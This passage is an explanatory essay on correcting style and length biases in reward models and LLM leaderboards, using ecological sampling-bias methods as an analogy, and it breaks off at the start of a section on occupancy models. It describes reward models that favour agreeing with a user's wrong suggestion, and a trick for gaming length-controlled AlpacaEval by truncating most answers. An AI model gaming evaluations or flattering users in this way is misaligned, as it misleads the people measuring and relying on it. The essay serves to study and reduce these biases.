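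In Community, the most important trait was low schooling, which almost coincides with membership in the second recruitment wave. That wave supplied about 13% of users, while only about 2% (roughly 15 people) were first-wave users with the same level of schooling. A botanist has the same problem when only one collector has covered a mountain, because no comparison can separate the collector's habits from the mountain's flora. The dataset's makers could separate the effects of schooling and recruitment by recruiting some graduates with the second wave's method.

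PRISM's users may have judged differently from one another despite the low figure for user traits, because the traits were things like age, country and education and would not capture a personal habit unrelated to any of them. The high figure for strength of preference in PRISM is partly a result of the training method, which required a larger difference in score where the user had stated a stronger preference. Community has no such ratings, so Verhoeven and colleagues estimated strength of preference there from other users' choices on the same prompts, and it still mattered most.

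The experiment probably shows more memorisation than a developer would normally get. The researchers trained on the data for three passes, although accuracy on new pairs was best after one (65% against 63% in PRISM, and 72% against 69% in Community). The individual scores are also imprecise because only five models had not seen a given pair. The contributions are associations and do not prove cause.

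Verhoeven and colleagues suggest testing reward models on groups of users or language models that are not in the training data. A developer can do this without training 25 models, by leaving out one recruitment wave, measuring accuracy on it, and then doing the same with a few random groups of users of the same size. If accuracy is much lower for the wave than for the random groups, the wave differs in a way the rest of the data does not cover. The test only requires a record of when each user joined.

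### Testing one feature at a time

A simpler check needs no information about raters. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed testing each individual feature of a language dataset for a link with the label. They reasoned that in a task that requires understanding, no word should reveal the answer by itself. Unlike a partial-input test, this method uses no model and identifies the cue directly.

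For preference data, an analyst takes the pairs in which only one answer has the feature and counts how often that answer won. If the feature makes no difference, the share should be close to 50%. Suppose the answer with a list wins 655 of 1,000 such pairs. Then

z = (0.655 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 1000) ≈ 9.8

The share is 9.8 standard errors away from an even split. Analysts usually consider a value beyond 2 significant, but testing 10,000 words will produce about 500 such values by chance. A threshold of about 4.6 keeps the chance of any false alarm below roughly 5%, and 9.8 is far above it.

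The formula assumes that the 1,000 votes are independent. If 20 raters supplied 50 votes each, and votes by the same rater correlate at 0.1, the 1,000 votes contain about as much information as 169 independent ones, and z falls to 4.0. So rater codes are useful here too, especially when a few people supply most of the votes.

With enough pairs, even a small effect can produce a large z. A feature that wins 50.5% of 100,000 pairs has a z of 3.2, although it hardly helps to predict which response wins. Opposite preferences can also cancel out. If raters prefer lists in 65% of technical questions and 35% of personal ones, and the dataset contains equal numbers of both, the overall share is 50% and z is 0. Repeating the test for each kind of prompt would reveal both preferences.

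A cue can be large and significant without being spurious. An answer with a serious factual error should lose far more than half of its comparisons, and the test would flag the error as strongly as it flags lists. Gardner and colleagues' assumption suits tasks where no single word should determine the label, but some features of an answer should affect preferences. Lists may win because raters mistake them for thoroughness, because they make instructions easier to follow, or because better models happen to use them more.

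Roadside plant collections are ambiguous in the same way. Daru and colleagues note that these collections probably contain too many species that thrive on disturbed ground. But those species do grow near roads, so an ecologist who removed every link between plants and roads from the data would also remove part of the plants' true distribution.

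## Correction by measuring the bias and holding it constant

An ecologist who knows that botanists prefer roadsides can keep the roadside records and correct for the bias. Warton, Renner and Ramp (2013), in *Model-Based Control of Observer Bias for the Analysis of Presence-Only Data*, proposed estimating how strongly distance to a road affects the number of records, then predicting the records as if every place were equally close to a road. People who evaluate language models do the same when they estimate how often a model would win if its answers were the same length as its opponent's.

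### How the method works

The method is for presence-only records, which show where someone reported a species but not where someone looked and found nothing. The ecologist first chooses two sets of variables. Environmental variables, such as rainfall, affect where the species grows. Bias variables, such as distance to a road, affect whether anyone reports it, but the ecologist assumes they don't affect where it grows.

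The ecologist then fits a model to the records:

log(expected records per km²) = a + f(environment) + g(bias variables)

Finally, the ecologist uses the fitted model to predict records at every location, keeping each location's actual environment but setting each bias variable to the same value everywhere, such as a distance of zero.

Suppose the model predicts 20 records in a square beside a road and nine in a square 5 km away, and each kilometre from the road lowers the logarithm of the predicted count by 0.3. Distance has then reduced the second figure by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. With the distance set to zero, the model predicts about 40 records in the remote square. The corrected map shows twice as many plants there as beside the road, although the uncorrected prediction was less than half as many records.

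The ecologist doesn't need to know the size of the bias beforehand, because the model estimates it by comparing similar environments at different distances from a road. Analysis of covariance, a statistical method, works the same way.

### The test on 62 species

Warton and colleagues tested the method on 62 species of trees and shrubs in a region of 86,227 km² near Sydney. They fitted the models to incidental sightings, using temperature, rainfall and the number of past fires as environmental variables, and distance to main roads and to urban areas as bias variables. They checked the predictions against systematic surveys, which recorded where species were absent as well as present. They divided the region into squares 32 km wide and tested each model only on squares whose sightings they had not used to fit it.

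Accuracy meant how often a model ranked a site with the species above one without it. The correction improved predictions for 52 of the 62 species, but the average gain was small.

For one species, *Eucalyptus apiculata*, the corrected map showed more trees in remote areas such as Wollemi National Park but was hardly more accurate than the uncorrected one. Warton and colleagues suggest that there were too few sightings of this species to estimate the bias well.

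### What the method requires

The chosen variables have to capture what influences where the observers go. If botanists also follow footpaths that the ecologist has not mapped, the bias from those footpaths remains.

The effect of the bias variables must also be additive, meaning that it doesn't depend on the environment. The model predicts a logarithm, so an extra kilometre from a road must reduce records by the same proportion everywhere. The common value chosen then doesn't affect the relative abundances on the map. If each kilometre instead lowered the logarithm by 0.1 in grassland and by 0.5 in forest, a map drawn for a distance of 10 km would show 55 times less forest abundance, relative to grassland, than a map drawn for zero. Warton and colleagues say that in such cases no method can recover a valid, bias-free description of how the species responds to its environment.

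The correction is less reliable when the bias variables are correlated with the environmental ones. Near Sydney, main roads tend to follow ridges and most people live near the coast, so accessible places differ from remote ones in elevation and climate. Few remote places resemble the accessible ones, so the model has little evidence for separating the effect of access from the effect of environment. Leaving out the bias variables would be worse, because the model would attribute the effects of observers' habits to the environment.

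Even a perfect correction gives only relative abundance, because the records don't show what share of roadside plants botanists report. The map can show that one valley has twice as many plants as another, but not how many either has.

*Importance and effectiveness of correction methods for spatial sampling bias* (Glad, Monnet and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of the method on the capercaillie, a large grouse whose males use more open forest than the females. Observers had chosen their own routes and recorded them with GPS. The study used the distance to these routes as the bias variable and set it to zero for the predictions.

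In a simulation where the true distribution of males was known, this correction raised the correlation between the predicted and true distributions from 0.38 to 0.91, although individual estimates became more variable. With the real birds, the estimated share of females was 34% both before and after the correction. In a systematic survey, females accounted for 41% of the signs of known sex, but there were only 29 such signs. The survey figure therefore has a standard error of about nine points and is too imprecise to show that 34% was wrong. The correction may also have misrepresented how detection declines with distance, since its simple distance term made the decline too slow even in the simulation.

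### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A comparison of two language models can take the same form, with the models in place of the environment and the difference in length as the bias variable. Suppose an evaluator fits this formula to one model's results against an opponent:

logit P(win) = 0.2 + 0.5 × (length difference in standard deviations)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer, the logit is 0.7 and the model wins 67% of the time. At equal length, the logit is 0.2 and the model wins 55% of the time.

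*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scored 50% against itself. Prompting it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its score to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the score to 22.9%.

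The regression has terms for the models, the difference in length and the difficulty of each instruction. The length term levels off, so very large differences count little more than large ones. The corrected score is the average win probability with the length term set to zero. With this correction, the baseline's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across six models, the relative spread between the concise, standard and detailed versions fell from 25% to 10%.

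The correction also changed the models' ranking. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were about half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its score went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models that were trained on preference data and wrote long answers fell eight places.

Dubois and colleagues also compared the scores with the ranking from users' votes on Arena. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Those votes had not yet been adjusted for length, so the improvement mainly suggests that the AI judge had favoured length more than people did. It doesn't show that the corrected score measures quality independently of people's own habits.

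A developer can exploit the correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving only the best ones intact. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and corrects for them. This trick raised the score of GPT-4's altered answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of the length term, which reduced the score to 12.2%. They also tried calculating separate win rates for longer and shorter answers and averaging the two, but the trick produced a larger gain under that method, 40.8 points.

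*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled score could still vary between 23% and 29% depending on the instructions it was given about length. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a model that has to write less may leave out something useful.

### Style control on public leaderboards

Arena follows the same approach with style control, which adjusts human votes for length and formatting. LMSYS, which then ran the site, divided the difference in each style feature by the two answers' combined total for that feature (*Does style matter?*, 2024). A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

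The coefficient for length was 0.249 on a standardised scale. Between otherwise equal models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031, so each would add less than one percentage point to the win rate. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists are often long. In the same way, a bias variable can pick up the effect of anything else that accompanies it, including quality.

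In the data behind Scale AI's Showdown ranking, the left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the right-hand one and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The full corrections moved some models several places in the ranking.

| Ranking | Model | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, August 2024 | ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
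| Arena, August 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Arena, August 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Arena, August 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Showdown, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| Showdown, September 2025 | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| Showdown, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |
| Showdown, September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 |

These ranks exaggerate some of the changes. Several models shared sixth place on Arena, so a modest change in score could move a model past many others.

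Arena still uses style control in its rankings, according to its *FAQ*, and has extended the approach to other biases. In May 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt ordinary chats, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a variable for each bias to the regression.

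Position is closely analogous to distance from a road, because appearing on the left can't make an answer better. The company variable is less clear-cut, because a related model may continue the conversation more consistently, which a user could reasonably value.

### Corrections inside reward models

A developer can also correct the reward model's scores before using them to train a policy. One method, calibration, estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. Like the ecological model, it assumes that the score is the sum of two separate parts, here quality and a bias that depends only on length.

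Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared calibration, a length penalty and their own method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. Their method finds neurons in the reward model whose activity correlates with length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt, and fixes each one at its median activity over a sample of 500 examples. The median serves the same purpose as the ecologist's common value, and the method applies it to fewer than 2% of the model's neurons.

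They tested the methods on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which style sometimes favours the better answer (easy pairs) and sometimes the worse one (hard pairs). The table shows accuracy for one reward model, FsfairX.

| Correction | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
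| Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Calibration raised accuracy by 30 points on the hard pairs but lowered it by 29 on the easy ones. The corrected model did better when the good answer was the plainer one, so calibration had reversed its preference for style instead of removing it. This reversal did not show in overall accuracy. Holding the neurons constant avoided the trade-off, but mainly because it changed little. In a second reward model, it raised accuracy by two points on hard pairs and lowered it by half a point on easy pairs.

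Shinoda and colleagues then used the reward models to label preference pairs and trained language models on them with DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with labels from FsfairX, calibration raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 37.8% to 43.1% but lowered the ordinary score from 49.7% to 47.1%. Fixing the neurons raised both scores, to 39.5% and 51.2%. Calibration therefore looks better to an evaluator who thinks length shouldn't count, and fixing the neurons looks better to one who thinks it should, although the correction was meant to settle that question.

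Fein and colleagues removed a direction from the reward model's internal state, a long list of numbers, instead of adjusting single neurons. They recorded the state for wordy and concise correct answers to the same mathematics problems, then averaged the states for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with wordiness. For each new answer, they subtracted the part of the state that lies along this direction before the model computed the reward.

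In the older DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In a newer model that penalised wordy answers, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. The same method could therefore reduce a bias in either direction. Average accuracy on that benchmark across five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The method also worked when reward models chose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. With a direction estimated from similar prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled score improved for four of the five models. Calibration did worse on both measures. The method also raised the accuracy of the selected answers to mathematics problems from 62.1% to 62.8%. That gain is small, but correctness is a more convincing test than a score that is itself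 adjusted for length.

### Which conditions hold for answers

A developer can count words exactly, so the bias variable is easier to measure than it is in ecology. But raters may respond to an impression of thoroughness, which also depends on tone, vocabulary and layout. Setting the length difference to zero leaves those influences in place.

The restriction to relative abundance matters little, because rankings and RLHF both depend only on differences in score. Developers still can't tell from the scores whether the best answer is good.

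The hardest assumption to meet is that the bias variable doesn't affect the thing of interest. Distance from a road doesn't affect whether a plant grows, except for some species that are affected by disturbed ground, but extra length can make an answer better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better.

Suppose 0.3 of the 0.5 length coefficient in the worked example comes from useful content and 0.2 from the raters' habit. A fair correction would subtract only the 0.2, giving a logit of 0.5 and a win rate of 62%. The observed 67% is then five points too high, and the 55% obtained by removing the whole length coefficient is seven points too low.

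On the logit scale, full correction is better than none only if habit accounts for more than half of the coefficient. The evaluator can estimate only the total of 0.5 from the votes, so they have to find habit's share another way, such as by having experts check whether the additional content is correct and useful.

Warton and colleagues could show which species their method helped because they had systematic surveys. Evaluators of language models have mostly checked their corrections against other votes or other AI judges, which may have the same preferences. The changes in rank show how much a correction matters, but not how often it moved a model closer to its correct rank.

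### What the correction removes by mistake

Scale AI's adjustment for loading time shows how a correction can remove a real advantage. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of thoroughness. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from second place to seventh. But reasoning takes time, and the reasoning versions of Claude models did better than the others on difficult prompts, so the adjustment probably removed some of the benefit of reasoning along with any bias towards slow answers.

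Stated confidence can also be informative. Fein and colleagues added the words "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured whether a reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question correctly. Removing the directions associated with confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Applying the correction at half strength left the second model's correlation almost unchanged.

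Bias towards agreeing with the user was even harder to correct. The five reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Fein and colleagues found no direction whose removal reduced this bias without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing some other loss. A model that never favoured agreement would lower an answer's score for confirming something true.

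### When the value of length depends on the prompt

A single correction for length also assumes that length has the same effect on every kind of prompt. Suppose an additional standard deviation of length raises the logit by 0.9 for requests for an explanation and by 0.1 for quick factual questions, and, for simplicity, that all of this effect comes from habit. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, an evaluator might estimate an average coefficient of 0.5.

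Two models with the same true advantage of 0.2, a win rate of 55%, would then get different results. Suppose the first writes longer answers only when explaining. Its logit on those prompts is 1.1, and the correction lowers it to 0.6, a win rate of 65%. Suppose the second writes longer answers only to quick questions. Its logit on those prompts is 0.3, and the correction lowers it to −0.2, a win rate of 45%. That is ten points too low, although the longer answers had raised the second model's win rate by only two points.

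Real votes show such differences. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of emotional tone on Arena, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask for an insult with prompts such as "Roast me". A single coefficient for a very negative tone averages these cases with cases where an insult would be unwelcome.

Arena encountered the problem with its search leaderboard, which ranks models that search the web. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected search votes differently than ordinary chat votes, and it made the uncorrected Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the difference.

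An evaluator can instead estimate a separate length coefficient for each kind of prompt. This relaxes the additivity assumption, but it requires enough votes on each kind and accounts only for differences between the chosen categories. It also doesn't show how much of the preference for length within each category is habit and how much reflects the value of longer answers. If longer explanations win because they explain more, a coefficient estimated only from requests for explanations will remove that advantage more thoroughly than the average coefficient did.

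## Correction by changing which examples are compared

To hold a bias constant, an analyst must first identify and measure it, as with distance from a road or the length of an answer. Ecologists also correct for bias without measuring it, by comparing records of one species with records of similar species made by the same kind of observer. A habit that affects both sets of records equally then cancels out. Developers can do something similar by changing which answers a reward model compares during training.

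### Similar species as a yardstick

A model of where a species lives usually compares the places where people recorded it with background points, which represent places where they could have found it. Software often spreads these points evenly over the map, as if people had searched everywhere equally. Phillips and colleagues (2009) proposed taking the points from the records of a target group of species that the same people look for in the same way.

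Suppose a roadside square and a remote square each contain 20 plants of one orchid species and 100 plants of other orchids. Botanists report 40% of the plants in the roadside square and 10% of those in the remote one. They therefore record 8 plants of the species and 40 other orchids by the road, and 2 and 10 in the remote square. The species appears four times as common by the road in the raw records, but its ratio to other orchids is one to five in both squares. An ecologist can compare these ratios without knowing the reporting rates, or even that roads affect them.

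The expected number of records is f × s for the species and a × s for the group, where f and a are their true densities and s is the share of plants that observers report. Dividing the first by the second gives f/a, because s cancels. If people report a showy species twice as often as the rest, the ratio doubles everywhere, so the map still shows the same relative pattern. The method fails if they favour the species only in some places.

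In *Ghost in the Prairie*, Ties, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used this approach to map habitat for the swift fox, a small predator of the American Great Plains. They collected 30,554 records of other land vertebrates from 96 people who had reported a swift fox on iNaturalist. After removing records with imprecise locations, they drew 10,000 background points from the rest.

### When the comparison group misleads

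The ratio f/a removes the effect of observers' habits but still depends on how common the group is. Warton and colleagues illustrate this with a species that occupies 20% of the map squares in each of two habitats, the second of which has twice as many species. The species accounts for 50% of all records in the first habitat and 25% in the second, so the ratio wrongly makes the species look half as common in the second.

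In a test on 62 tree and shrub species, holding road distance constant gave better predictions than using a target group for 40 species and worse predictions for 22. The average difference was not statistically significant, because the target group did much better on four species.

Botella, Joly and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in presence-only niche models related to sampling effort and species niches*, simulated species along an environmental gradient to work out when the method goes wrong. They used 20,000 records at a time, so chance had almost no effect. When the group as a whole was equally common everywhere, the method recovered the true distribution however unevenly people had searched. When the group was concentrated in some conditions, the estimate shifted away from those conditions. For example, if a group is ten times denser in valleys than on mountains, a species that is equally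 common in both will seem ten times more common on mountains.

The error was larger for species that tolerate a wide range of conditions and for those living at the edge of the group's range. Botella and colleagues recommend choosing a group of species that together are common in as many environments as possible. Including the species being modeled also helps, because some background points then fall wherever it occurs. They advise against the method for a species that reaches environments where the group is nearly absent.

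This problem could affect the fox map. Built-up land was the model's strongest predictor, and foxes seemed to avoid it. Traffic and poison make real avoidance plausible, but people also report many other animals in towns, which would make foxes look scarcer there than they are. The model's good test scores don't rule this out, because the tests used the same kind of background points.

### Thinning records from popular places

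Ecologists can also drop some records from places that people visit too often. In spatial thinning, a program removes records at random until no two are closer together than a chosen distance. Ties and colleagues chose 1.8 km, the average radius of a swift fox's home range, so two records closer than that might well be of the same animal. Thinning the records and removing those with imprecise locations cut their fox records from 115 to 62.

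Thinning loses data and also flattens real clusters. If foxes are denser in one valley, the program removes more records there, just as it would if the valley were merely popular with hikers. Thinning also cannot fill gaps, and none of the 115 records came from Texas, the state the researchers most wanted to map.

### Dropping preference pairs

A developer can remove examples from preference data in much the same way. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in length, in bands of 10, and balanced the data so that the chosen answer was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. On the Stack Exchange data, the policy wrote shorter answers than the model it started from, and judges preferred them. But on the RLCD data, the reward still correlated strongly with length.

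If the longer answer wins 650 of 1,000 pairs, balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often keeps all 350 losses but only 350 of the wins. Losing 30% of the pairs makes any estimate from the data about 20% less precise. If the longer answer wins 800 of the 1,000 pairs, only 400 pairs remain after balancing.

Balancing can also create a bias. Suppose the raters had no habit, and longer answers won 65% of the time because they were better. In 100 pairs where the answers are equally good, the longer answer wins 50 and the shorter answer wins 50. To balance the whole dataset, the developer keeps only 54% of the pairs that the longer answer won, so about 27 of those 50 remain. The shorter answer now wins 65% of the equal pairs, and a reward model that can judge quality will learn to penalise length. Balancing gives the right result only if habit caused the whole imbalance.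 The same condition applies to removing the whole length coefficient from a leaderboard.

Dropping only the pairs that differ in style but not substance leaves the style cue in the others. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, studied pairs in which the chosen answer was a reference answer and the rejected one came from the model being trained. About two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. If a developer dropped the pairs containing those correct answers, the reference style would still predict the winner in every remaining pair.

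Another correction reversed the labels of the style-only pairs and gave them just enough weight to cancel the style cue. With two pairs that differ in fact and three that differ only in style, each reversed pair gets a weight of two-thirds, so the cue's total is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. This version improved the model's accuracy on questions about stories, which ordinary DPO did not. The cancellation is exact only at the first training step, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. A uniform style difference is plausible when one source wrote all the chosen answers and one model wrote all the rejected ones, but less plausible for ordinary preference data.

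### Giving suspect pairs less weight

Dropping pairs from the training data wastes human judgements. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite a project that kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. Their own method, patterning, keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. They estimated how extra weight on each training pair would affect a reward model's losses on RM-Bench. They then calculated weights that should improve its results on the hard pairs, where style favours the worse answer, while worsening them on the easy ones. In a finer version, they set separate targets for subjects such as chat and code.

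In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) prepared versions of each pair's chosen answer with plainer formatting, wording or tone and measured how much the reward model's preference changed. The more it changed, the less the pair counted, down to a minimum of 10%. They repeated the measurement throughout training.

| Reward model | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
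| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, finer patterning | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |

The simpler version of patterning gained 14 points on hard pairs and lost 14 on easy ones, in line with its targets. The researchers used the same benchmark both to set the weights and to measure the gains. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the simpler version and by 4.3 points with the finer one.

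DynaCF gained on hard pairs with almost no loss on easy ones, although the gain was only 4.6 points for the larger Qwen3-8B. Overall accuracy fell to 66.4% when the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, presumably because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts that the test was meant to find.

### Rewriting the losing answer

An ecologist can only use comparison species that people have already recorded, but a developer can create new examples to compare. In counterfactual augmentation, the developer adds pairs in which the losing answer contains a cue.

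Bharadwaj and colleagues searched the Skywork preference data for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, then paired this version with the original chosen answer, which remained the preferred answer. They mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual, then trained the reward models further.

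On the altered test pairs, the models' average rate of disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

Individual features differed widely from this average. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The reward models had not favoured either of these two features more than people did, so the added pairs moved the models further from human preferences. The answer with the feature always loses in these pairs, so training continues to penalise the feature even after the model's preference matches people's. A developer therefore has to measure human preferences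 first and add pairs only for features that the model favours more than people do.

Rewriting also changes more than the intended feature. In each added pair, only the losing answer is a GPT-4o rewrite, so any other habit of GPT-4o's becomes a cue for losing. The ecologists had a similar problem with a comparison group that had preferences of its own. The researchers had avoided this problem in their test pairs by comparing two rewrites. A longer rewrite might also add facts that make the rejected answer the better one, which would make the new label wrong.

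### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, built new pairs without rewriting anything. They reasoned that a preference should depend on how well an answer fits the prompt, while cues such as length or bold text are visible without the prompt. For each prompt, they borrowed the chosen and rejected answers from two other prompts and labelled the new pairs by two rules:

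- An answer written for the prompt beats a borrowed one, even if raters had originally rejected it.
- Two borrowed answers tie.

Each original pair yields eight new pairs of the first kind and six of the second. In the first kind, half of the winners and half of the losers are answers that raters had originally chosen, so before any filtering, a habit that distinguishes chosen from rejected answers doesn't help predict the winner. This is the closest counterpart to a target group, because the borrowed answers come from the same sources and have the same habits. It also works on cues that nobody has named, as long as they don't depend on the prompt.

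Most of the new pairs were too easy to teach the model anything, since a recipe obviously doesn't answer a question about tax. The researchers checked a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set still grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

To test the method on a known cue, the researchers added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers, then trained one reward model in the ordinary way and another with the extra pairs. They generated 8 or 64 answers per prompt, put the same words in front of a random 5% to 50% of them, and had each model pick the best. The model trained with the extra pairs was less likely to pick an answer with the added words.

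On RewardBench, a general benchmark, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that such cues affect mathematics and code less, so the extra pairs had little to correct there. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and its length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Without the length correction, the score rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, so most of the apparent gain depends on how the evaluator treats length.

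The tied pairs contributed little. Without them, the length-controlled score was 51.7%, and the score on a second benchmark was slightly higher. However, both answers in each tied pair were off-topic, so these pairs may teach a model little about answers that people would actually compare.

### Why a tie pushes only on the cue

In tie training, the developer supplements the ordinary data with pairs of equally good answers that differ in a cue, and labels each answer the winner half the time.

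Suppose a reward model scores the longer of two equally good answers 0.62 higher. The answers do not differ in quality, so the whole 0.62 comes from the cue. When the label favours the longer answer, the model gives the labelled loser a probability of 35%, and training raises the weight on length in proportion. When the label favours the shorter one, the probability is 65%, and training lowers the weight. The average effect is a push of 0.15 against length. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues give the general formula:

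average push against the cue = (β/2) × tanh(m/2) × d

Here m is the difference in score, d is the difference in the cue, and tanh is a function that is zero at zero and levels off at 1. Ties do not directly change how much the model values quality, because the two answers are equal in quality. As the model stops relying on length, m approaches zero and the correction shrinks, so ties do not overshoot the way counterfactual augmentation can. The ordinary pairs still train the model to value quality, and their effect is stronger once the model relies less on length.

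The effect is stronger when there are more ties and when their answers differ more in the cue. In the earlier formula for the weight on a cue, ties increase S, the average squared difference in the cue, relative to the other averages. In the worked example where the model can judge half of the pairs, the weight on length is 0.31 without ties. It falls to 0.23 if ties make up a quarter of the data and differ in length as much as ordinary pairs, and to 0.13 if they differ twice as much.

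The hotel experiment showed the same pattern. Under the reversed correlation, ties whose members differed strongly in the irrelevant details raised accuracy to 87%, while the same number of ties whose members differed little raised it only to 77%. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed at 91% to 92%. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* reports that a dataset of 32,000 pairs, a quarter of them ties, raised accuracy to about 70% in the neural network that had stayed at 25%.

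That essay also argues that ties reduce reliance on cues nobody has thought of, as long as some tied answers differ in them. This follows from the formula, which does not require anyone to identify the cue. Balancing and counterfactual augmentation, by contrast, require the developer to choose a feature first. But in the experiments with language models, the researchers chose the cues themselves, so the claim remains untested on natural preference data.

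### Selecting the most useful ties

If a model already gives both answers in a tie the same score, training on that tie doesn't change the model and wastes time. *Selective Tie Learning* first trains a model on ordinary pairs, uses it to score a pool of candidate ties, and keeps those whose two answers differ most in score. A new model then trains on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. A second rule, which takes more compute, also estimates whether training on each tie would help, since some ties can increase the model's reliance on cues. This rule did about as well as the simpler one on the hotel task and worse on a task with emojis.

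In the emoji task, the safe answer was always the better one, and during training it usually contained more emojis. The test reversed the emoji pattern. Moya and colleagues made each tie by removing every emoji from a copy of the safe answer. With 500 ties selected by the simple rule, accuracy on the reversed test was 68.4%, compared with 59.3% for 500 random ties. On the hotel task, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%, and 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones.

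These ties were equal by construction. In ties declared by human raters, a large difference in score could also mean that the raters had missed a real difference in quality. The simple rule would select those pairs, and training on them would teach the model to ignore a difference that matters. Before using the rule on such ties, a developer should have experts recheck the selected pairs. The study does not establish how to build reliable ties or how many to use.

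### Who decides that two answers are equal

Many raters can already declare a tie, and the tie-training essay suggests that companies use these pairs instead of discarding them. But a rater's habit will also affect which answers they call equal. If the habit adds 0.5 to the longer answer's score, the rater will call two answers equal when the shorter one is better by 0.5. Training the model to score such answers equally teaches it to add the same 0.5 for length, which is the habit the ties were supposed to remove.

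The essay acknowledges that a tie is no more reliable than the judgement of whoever declares it. If raters supply quick votes and experts supply carefully checked ties, the ties can still reduce reliance on cues that mislead only the raters, but errors that both groups share will remain.

A developer can have a language model change an answer's style and then check that its quality is the same, instead of asking someone to pick the better answer. The difficulty of this check depends on the cue. Removing emojis leaves every fact in place, so almost anyone can confirm that the two versions are equally good. Cutting an answer from 800 words to 400 may remove something useful, and hurried raters are bad at judging whether it did.

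## Correction by repeated observation and a reference survey

A developer who doubts one hurried judgement can collect several on the same pair. Ecologists similarly revisit a site where they found nothing, because the animal may have been there unnoticed. Repeated visits let them estimate how often they miss a species, even if they never learn exactly which sites it occupies.

### The occupancy model

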